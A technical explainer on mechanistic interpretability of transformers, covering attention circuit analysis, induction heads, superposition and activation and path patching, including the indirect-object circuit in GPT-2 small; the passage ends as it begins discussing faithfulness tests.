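# Activation patching, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs as successors to the circuit analysis of attention

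## Transformers and the first circuit analyses of attention

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, in enough detail that a person could follow the steps. Training gradually adjusts a network's weights, of which a large language model has billions, until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what any single weight is for, so researchers have to work out how the network computes its outputs afterwards, by analyzing the parts of the trained network.

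Before 2021, the main circuit analysis project studied networks that classify images. The first comparable project for language models came from Anthropic, where *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explained very small models by reading the weights of their attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another. Three other tools have extended this work to full-size models. Activation patching swaps a model's internal states and measures how the output changes. Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of features, each of which may represent one concept inside the model. Attribution graphs trace how such features affect one another on a given prompt. Much of the 2021 paper's description of a transformer carries over to all three.

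### What a transformer computes

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. These pieces, called tokens, are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. The vocabulary in the 2021 study had about 50,000 tokens. Most language models today are transformers, networks that repeat the same pair of layers many times. GPT-3, a large model at the time of the study, had 96 such pairs.

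First an embedding matrix, W_E, maps each token to a vector (a list of numbers). The model then carries one vector per token position, called the residual stream, through its layers. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads from the vector by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back without overwriting the vector. At the end the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the vector at each position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

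The attention layer in each pair consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each of which copies information from some token positions to others. For each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, which determines how much it draws from each. These weights sum to one and make up the head's attention pattern. The other layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, projects the result back to the original size, and adds it to the stream. Therefore, only attention can move information between positions.

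Elhage and colleagues treat the residual stream as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the token embedding and everything earlier layers have added, so the input to any later component can be split exactly by source. If an early layer writes to the stream with the matrix W_out and a later one reads from it with the matrix W_in, the product W_in W_out gives the strength of their direct connection, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. Because the stream is linear, rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no special reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful.

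### Reading a one-layer model

The 2021 study started with models that had no MLPs and at most two attention layers. It also left out biases and layer normalisation (a step that rescales the vector before it enters each layer). The study treated these last two omissions as a matter of tidiness, but described leaving out the MLPs as a major weakness.

Textbooks describe attention as concatenating the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiplying the result by one matrix. This is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, W_O, multiplying each head's output by its own block, and adding the results to the residual stream. Heads in the same layer are therefore independent, and their effects add up.

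A single head then works as follows. From the vector x_j at each position j it computes a value vector, W_V x_j. It mixes the value vectors according to its attention pattern A and multiplies the mixture by W_O. The output at position i is

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

W_V and W_O never act apart from each other, so only their product counts. W_O W_V is the OV circuit, the part of the head that sets what it copies once it attends. The pattern A comes from two other matrices. Each position has a query, W_Q x_i, and a key, W_K x_j, and the dot product of query and key is the attention score between the two positions. With x standing for all the vectors together,

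A = softmax(xᵀW_QᵀW_K x)

Again only a product matters. W_QᵀW_K is the QK circuit, which sets where the head attends.

The separation is useful because it lets us treat the attention patterns on their own. In an attention-only model, if we store every attention pattern from one run and hold those patterns fixed in a second, the logits become a linear function of the tokens. The only difficult part to analyze is therefore where the heads attend, since everything after that is matrix multiplication.

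Matrix multiplication can be expanded like a product of brackets in school algebra, and this is the step that Elhage and colleagues call path expansion. A one-layer model embeds, attends and unembeds. Multiplying out gives, for the logits at position i, with t_j marking which token stands at position j and h running over the heads,

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

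Each term is one path through the model from an input token to the output. The first path skips the attention heads and depends only on the current token, so it can represent only statistics about which token tends to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other path runs through a single head.

Each of a head's two circuits becomes a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The OV table, W_U W_O W_V W_E, shows how much attending to one token raises the logit of every other. The QK table, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, shows how high each token scores as a target for another token's attention. With 50,000 tokens, a table has 2.5 billion entries, so in practice researchers sort the entries and read the largest.

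Elhage and colleagues found mostly copying, in which a head attends to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raises that token's logit. Some heads partly specialise in a less obvious case caused by tokenizers, which often keep " Ralph" with its leading space as one token but split "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" where no space precedes it. At "R", these heads attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to count copying heads without reading the billions of entries in the OV tables. A positive eigenvalue of an OV table means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. They warn that the statistic is good evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix can have all its eigenvalues positive and still lower some tokens' own logits.

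The tables also predicted mistakes. Separate tables describe where a head attends and what it outputs, so a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay". The models made many errors of this type. The result is modest but unusual, because the explanation for a strange output came from the weights and didn't require a search through examples.

The tables can also be misread. A zero entry may only mean that another head already performs that function, and QK entries for different queries are not on a common scale. The tables contain billions of entries, more than anyone can keep in mind.

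### Composition and the induction head

In a model with two attention layers, second-layer heads read a residual stream that first-layer heads have already written to. A second-layer head reads through three matrices, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways. In Q-composition the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, and in K-composition it enters the key. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition it enters the value, which changes what the later head moves. Two heads linked through values behave like one new head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is A²A¹ (the superscripts number the heads), and its OV circuit is the product of the two originals. For example, if each head attends one token back, the virtual head attends two tokens back.

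"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that virtual heads mattered little in its two-layer model. The test was to run the model repeatedly with frozen attention patterns, substituting stored outputs from earlier runs to cut off all paths above a chosen length. The longer paths contributed only a small part of the model's accuracy. The composition that mattered was through keys, with several second-layer heads using the output of one first-layer head to compute their keys. This produced induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

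In this example, each word of the text "Mr Dursley was the director … Mr" counts as one token, and the task is to predict the word after the second "Mr".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At "Dursley" it attends to "Mr", and its OV circuit adds to the residual stream at "Dursley" a vector that amounts to "the token before this one was Mr".
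2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "Mr" from the token standing there.
3. The same head forms a key at every earlier position. Its W_K reads from the part of the stream where the previous-token head has written, so the key at "Dursley" encodes "Mr", and the key at "was" encodes "Dursley".
4. The query for "Mr" matches the key that encodes "Mr". The attention score at "Dursley" is high, and softmax turns it into most of the head's attention.
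5. The head's OV circuit is a copying circuit. It takes the token at the attended position, "Dursley", and raises the logit for "Dursley" as the next token.

In symbols, write e(Mr) for the embedding of "Mr" and put a superscript p on the matrices of the previous-token head. The part of the attention score that does the work is

e(Mr)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O^p W_V^p e(Mr)

The chain of matrices in the middle compares two tokens. If it gives high values whenever they are the same, the head has its matching rule. A one-layer model cannot implement this rule, because its key at "Dursley" depends only on "Dursley" and not on the token before it.

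The rule does not depend on which tokens are involved, so Elhage and colleagues tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together is no help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the previous copy. In the weights of all the induction heads, both the matching chain and the OV circuit had strongly positive eigenvalues, as the proposed mechanism requires. When the current token has no earlier occurrence, an induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and moves almost no information from it.

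The diagram of which heads compose with which was later corrected because of a bug in the code behind it. The corrected version keeps the link from the previous-token head but shows more composition than the original. Two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which presumably lets them match on a longer stretch of text. So the five steps above describe the simplest form of the mechanism, and even a toy model can have a somewhat more complex one.

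The example also bears on an older argument about whether attention patterns explain anything. Plotting the patterns alone would show the second "Mr" attending to "Dursley", which is informative about the prediction, but would not show why the head attends there. The previous-token head would seem unimportant, even though the prediction depends on it.

### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads produce most in-context learning, even in large models. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Loss is the penalty a model incurs for giving the right next token a low probability.

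Because weights were too hard to read in models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues redefined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it must raise that token's logit. A head that meets this definition might use the same mechanism as in the two-layer model or a different one. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they saw signs of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head copies over the position of the previous occurrence and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

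Of the 34 models studied, all those with more than one layer went through the same change early in training. After roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, in-context learning jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss) and then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training curve had a visible bump there. On the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, models got better after the jump at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which the text repeats several times. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier cases of "Mrs".

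That is a correlation, though a striking one. For the large models it rests on only about 15 snapshots of training. Olsson and colleagues also name the obvious rival explanation themselves: perhaps what the model acquires at that moment is the general ability to compose layers, and induction heads are one product of it among several. Why a model grows several induction heads, and why they appear so suddenly, was still unclear when Singh and colleagues took up those questions in 2024 in *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*

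Two experiments intervened on the models instead of only observing them. In the first, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key became an adjustable blend of the current token's key and the previous token's, which builds in step 1 of the mechanism. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In the second, the researchers ablated heads, removing each head's contribution while the model ran. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The ablations are the strongest evidence in the paper, but they cover only small models.

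The evidence for large models consisted of examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, heads that met the definition on random tokens also matched text that was not repeated exactly. In a text given in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in the earlier language that corresponded to the next word of the translation. Another head was given invented lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number encodes the combination of categories, and put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These examples make it plausible that one matching mechanism covers much more than verbatim repetition, but they do not show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on it.

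Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, and the grades fall as the models grow:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Later work challenged the bottom right-hand cell. In-context learning has a second, more common meaning, few-shot learning, which Olsson and colleagues had deliberately set aside. In few-shot learning, a prompt gives a few worked examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the model has to complete a new one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested which heads this depends on in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

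The rival candidates were function vector heads, which Todd and colleagues had introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They found that the average output of certain heads over many prompts for one task compactly encodes the task. Adding that vector to the model's computation on a prompt without useful examples makes the model perform the task. To test a head's effect, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the example pairs so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, replaced the head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how far the score of the right answer recovered. Some of these heads resemble induction heads in ordinary use. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the heads with the largest effects mostly attend to the answers in the example pairs, yet several of them fail the induction test on repeated random tokens.

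Induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlap. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 per cent of heads on each score, and in seven of the 12 models no head appeared in both sets. But the scores correlate, and a typical function vector head is at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the best induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Earlier studies, and Yin and Steinhardt's own first attempt, had found that removing induction heads hurts few-shot accuracy. When they removed induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell only about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size.

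The result reversed on the older measure, the difference between early and late loss. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects narrowed as models grew. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as in-context learning.

The design favours function vector heads in a comparison of few-shot accuracy, because their score measures their effect on few-shot answers, while the score for induction heads measures an attention pattern on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on one set of tasks and tested them on another, which avoids the most obvious circularity but doesn't remove this advantage. The advantage alone would not explain why removing the pure induction heads reduces the larger models' few-shot accuracy so little.

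Snapshots of seven models during training suggest how induction heads and function vector heads are related. Induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads start with high induction scores that later decline, while no head shifts the other way. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning induction first helps models learn the more abstract function vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads might perform both functions, but find this harder to reconcile with the harm done by removing function vector heads that have low induction scores. Neither idea explains the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

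This evidence weakens the larger hypothesis of 2022, at least for few-shot learning, but does not contradict the five-step mechanism. It also shows the risk of moving from a proof about a small model to a conjecture about a large one.

### Where weight reading stalled

When weight reading works, it supports stronger claims than an experiment on a hundred prompts can. The induction mechanism in the two-layer model follows from the matrices, so it covers token sequences that nobody has fed to the model. The method worked in toy models but then ran into several obstacles at once.

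MLPs were the first obstacle. Path expansion requires everything between input and output to be linear once the attention patterns are fixed, but an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, so the matrices on either side of it cannot be multiplied together. One can still write down what feeds a neuron in the first layer and how a neuron in the last layer affects the logits, but following a path through a neuron requires knowing what that neuron represents. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Since many heads also exchange information with MLPs, Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could explain less than the remaining third.

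Heads were also harder to interpret in large models. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model both translated between languages and passed the test for verbatim copying, so a short label would describe only part of what it did. A single role may also be spread over several heads (see the later section on where attention heads look). Larger models have more pairs of heads that could combine into a virtual head, each with its own table of token-to-token effects. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes about half a million such pairs.

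The third obstacle is that individual neurons in a language model's MLPs are hard to interpret, although they had seemed the natural units to study, as they had been in much of the work on image networks. Most of them are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept, but whether the model itself uses a given direction has to be tested.

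A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three overlapping features if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A neuron that sets negative values to zero discards the −0.5, so no information is lost. If two features are active together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1 because the other interferes with it. The scheme therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time. This is usual in language, since most concepts are absent from most sentences. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for very many directions that are nearly at right angles.

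Superposition and polysemantic neurons are different, though the literature often conflates them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. A neuron can also respond to several concepts because the feature directions do not align with the neurons, even when there are enough dimensions for each feature to have its own. The same paper questions whether features are single directions.

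In 2021, Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the residual stream carries information from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions, and concluded that it must do so in superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) then demonstrated superposition in tiny purpose-built networks, where both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons formed. It describes superposition as likely to occur in real models too, but expresses much less confidence that the geometric arrangements found in the tiny networks do. Superposition in large models remains a hypothesis, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as one, citing as support that learned features are often much less ambiguous than neurons and that some of them demonstrably change a model's behaviour.

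Superposition also explains why the 2021 framework relied on eigenvalues. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the framework, said that the group had used eigenvalues because it had no way to extract features. In his restatement, the OV circuit of a copying head maps a feature X ("the token here is X") to say(X), a feature that pushes the model to output X. The previous-token head maps X to prev(X) ("the token before this one was X"). The framework had used token embeddings and unembeddings as rough substitutes for such features, which is tolerable in a small model where little else is going on. Olah also rewrote the QK circuit of the induction head as a match between X at the query and prev(X) at the key. The note reports no new experiment, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting, but it shows that the older results still hold when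 restated in terms of features.

### The order in which the tools appeared

The three later tools are successors to this work only in a loose sense. Activation patching developed alongside weight reading, and Vig and colleagues were already swapping internal states in language models in 2020, a year before the framework. Sparse autoencoders are more clearly a successor. In the second half of 2023, Anthropic published the features that one such network had extracted from a one-layer transformer, as a direct response to the problem of polysemantic neurons. Attribution graphs followed in 2025.

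Activation patching was designed to find which parts of a full-size model, including its MLPs, a behaviour depends on, without reading the weights. Sparse autoencoders were meant to extract features from superposition, so that researchers could study units with one meaning instead of neurons. Attribution graphs were meant to recover the paths that the MLPs had blocked, by tracing how one feature leads to the next on a single prompt. The first graphs took the attention patterns as given, so they could not explain why a head attends to a particular token, as the QK circuit had done for "Mr Dursley". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) returned to that question.

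## Activation patching: evidence from swapping internal states

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of a model with the corresponding state from a run on another input, and measures the change in the output. It works on full-size models, but its results apply only to the kind of prompts tested, unlike a mechanism read from the weights.

### The procedure

The most familiar example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, almost always prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. To find out which heads this depends on, a researcher takes these steps:

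1. Run the model on this sentence, the clean prompt, and store (or cache) its internal states.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which differs in some way that changes the answer. If "Mary" replaces the second "John", the right continuation becomes "John".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one state, such as the output of one head, with the state from step 1. The model recomputes everything after that point.
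4. Compare the output of this patched run with the outputs of the other two.

The usual measurement is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts different prompts on one scale:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 in the patched run. The effect is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75, so patching this one state restores three quarters of what the corruption removed. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A head that works against the right answer gets a negative value.

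A full experiment repeats step 3 for every head, or for every layer and position. Large models have so many parts that researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead, which is somewhat less accurate.

### What one result supports

The corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The states in that run also reflect that the text is in English and gives a fact about a location. Setting a state to zero removes all of this information. Patching in a state from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching in one from an Italian version of the original sentence changes only the language.

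In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 50-", with various numbers. The model continued them with another number 88.1 per cent of the time. When they replaced the output of head 5.6 (layer 5, head 6, counting from zero) with its output on a prompt whose number they had blurred with random noise, the figure fell to 82.5 per cent. When the replacement came from a prompt with a different number, the figure was 88.0 per cent. They suggest that this head helps the model recognise that the prompt contains a number. Comparing prompts with different numbers cannot reveal this, because both contain one.

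A positive result therefore shows only that the patched state carries information that matters to the contrast being tested, on the prompts used. It does not show how the model computed that information or what later layers do with it.

Patching results are easy to overinterpret. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used patching to look for planning in Qwen3 models as they completed rhymes. One prompt began "The children laughed in bliss". When a patch replaced the state at "bliss" with the state at "joy" from a second prompt, the model ended the next line with "toy". But the patch was at layer 1, where the state is still close to the word's embedding, so it did little more than swap the two words. Evidence of a stored plan would have to come from a later position, such as the line break, and patches there had no clear effect in any of the models, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

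### The two directions

The procedure above copies clean states into a corrupted run to test whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also copy corrupted states into a clean run to test whether a state is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, although neither needs random noise.

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run can identify different parts of the model than patching corrupted activations into a clean run. Suppose two parts, A and B, feed the output, and the model gives the right answer only if both carry the clean information. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run leaves the answer wrong, because the other is still corrupted, so this experiment misses both parts. Corrupting either one in a clean run makes the answer wrong, which shows that the model needs both.

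If either part is enough, restoring A or B alone brings back the answer. But corrupting only A in a clean run leaves the answer unchanged, because B still produces it.

| How A and B combine | Clean state into corrupted run | Corrupted state into clean run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND (both needed) | Finds neither | Finds both |
| OR (either is enough) | Finds both | Finds neither |

In real models, a head that depends on an earlier head behaves roughly like an AND gate, and a head with a backup behaves roughly like an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the general version for circuits built from such gates. It also adds a third gate, the ADDER, and shows that patching in either direction recovers all of its inputs.

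The direction of patching can also determine whether it finds early components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by producing the logit for "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, corrupted-into-clean patching finds the two embeddings, the head and the neuron, while clean-into-corrupted patching finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean value already reflects what the earlier components did, so restoring it recovers the answer without them. A late state can therefore pass the sufficiency test even when earlier components did most of the computation.

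Recent experiments often patch in both directions and add controls. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) does this in three small open models, comparing each patch with a random perturbation of equal size and with a patch that replaces a state with itself. Replacing a state with itself should change nothing, so any effect points to an error in the code.

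### Noise, swapped tokens and averages

One way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of its subject, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using a method called causal tracing. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. They then restored clean states one at a time and recorded how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

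In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues also restored a state while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but they kept it when the attention layers were held in the same way instead. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

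This picture depends partly on how the subject is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on 145 pairs of facts. When they added noise to the subject, they saw a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak hardly stood out. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They do not call the noise result an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks the swap produced the sharper peak.

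Meng and colleagues had also restored the MLPs of several adjacent layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, joint patching gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum, and single layers showed only a weak peak. Patching a window therefore measures the combined effect of its layers and reveals little about any one of them.

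Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise and swapped tokens give different results because noise pushes the model into states that never occur on real text. Their evidence comes from three heads in GPT-2 small that copy names to the output. On clean sentences about Mary and John, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, the pattern remains, with the roles of the names reversed. After noise, it breaks down, with 0.26 of the attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. The noise disturbed the mechanism as well as the information passing through it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it supports their advice to swap tokens whenever possible.

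Swapping is not always possible, because states have to line up position by position and prompts with the same content can differ in length. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) ran into this problem with rewrites that add an explicit negation, which takes extra tokens. Adding noise instead avoids the problem, and this method is still used. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing with the same noise level to models that fill in masked words, and reports the normalised effect as a percentage.

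Ablation needs no second prompt. Researchers can set a part's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on the part's average output as a constant. Mean ablation substitutes that average, which keeps what is constant across the prompts, such as the fact that a head outputs some name, and removes what varies, such as which name. The average depends on which prompts go into it, so researchers still have to choose what to compare against.

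### The choice of metric

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. Logits, unlike probabilities, are a linear function of the residual stream, apart from the final normalisation. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also cancels any effect that raises both candidate answers equally, such as that of a head that promotes "Mary" and "John" along with every other name.

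The choice of metric can change where a behaviour seems to be located. In the factual-recall experiment with swapped subjects, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers. The last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The emphasis on the last token in the causal tracing results is therefore partly due to the use of probabilities.

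A probability metric can also miss parts that harm performance. GPT-2 small has two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the score of the right name. After the swap, the probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, so a negative effect had to reach −0.027. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022 and was not detected. With the logit difference, they detected both heads.

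The logit difference can also mislead, because a corrupted run puts a high probability on the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model may lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics, since these take almost no extra compute once the model has run. They discourage using accuracy in an exploratory search, because most components contribute too little to change the top answer alone.

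### Testing a connection

Patching an early head changes the input to everything after it. If the output changes, the head may act on the output directly, through one later head, or through many. Path patching separates these cases by testing a connection between two parts of the model, such as from one head (the sender) to the query input of a later head (the receiver). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to trace how GPT-2 small chooses between the names Mary and John.

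1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one, and store the states of both runs.
2. Run it on the original prompt again. Replace the sender's output with its corrupted version and hold every other head to its original output. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Record the query that the receiver would compute under these conditions.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only that query replaced. Let everything later recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

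Because step 2 freezes all the other heads, the sender's change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. A large drop in step 4 means the model uses this connection. The receiver can also be a key, a value or the final state from which the model computes its logits.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to test whole hypotheses about which paths in a model matter. They feed a different input to all the other paths, and if the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change. They tried this on the 2021 account of induction heads, using a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. On their scale, 0 per cent means the hypothesis does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100 per cent means it reproduces the model's loss on every token.

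The five-step mechanism alone scored 28.2 per cent. Allowing for first-layer heads that mostly restate the token at their own position raised this to 48.6 per cent, and matching on up to three tokens raised it to 55.2 per cent. Examination of the remaining failures showed that one of the two induction heads also raised the score of earlier tokens that tend to repeat, whatever had preceded them. Including this effect brought the total to 73.5 per cent.

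Reading the weights had shown that the textbook mechanism exists, and path patching showed that it explains less than a third of what these heads contribute on ordinary text, even in a toy model.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published what they believed was the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of predicting a sentence's indirect object. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the subject is John and the indirect object is Mary. A simple rule is enough to solve the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

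The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no single right answer.

They explained the behaviour with 26 attention heads in seven classes:

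| Class | Heads | Position | Attends mainly to | Job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name mover | 3 | Last word | "Mary" | Copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last word | "Mary" | Lowers the score of that name |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last word | Second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
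| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went", the word after the first "John" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Supplies the induction heads' match |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last word | Varies | Copies the name if the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They first patched the path from each head to the logits. Patching three of the heads, the name movers, caused a large drop in the logit difference, and patching two others caused a large rise. On average, 0.59 of the name movers' attention was on "Mary", and the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the state at each name by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. The original name was among the top five tokens more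 than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Next they looked for whatever makes the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads, and corrupting those paths moved attention back to the first "John". These S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. To separate them, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences where one signal was reversed or random. A simple sum fits the results with an average error of 7 per cent of the original logit difference:

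logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and a random name counts as 0. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal. With both signals reversed, the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but their output contains the position of the first, so earlier heads must have written that information at the second "John". Patching the S-inhibition heads' values identified these earlier heads as the duplicate token heads and the induction heads. Patching the induction heads' keys showed that they depend on the previous token heads.

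Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads last, and unexpectedly. To check for copies they had missed, they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over the copying, an example of what researchers later called self-repair.

Zhang and Nanda tested whether plain activation patching would find the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They patched one head at a time, swapping the second "John" and measuring the logit difference. This detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers and neither of the two main duplicate token heads. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones, nearly every variant of the method detected all three name movers. The choice of token to corrupt mattered as much as the method. Wang and colleagues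 had also needed path patching and a good deal of manual inspection.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

An explanation involving 26 heads could be wrong in several ways, and Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. M denotes the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name sentences.

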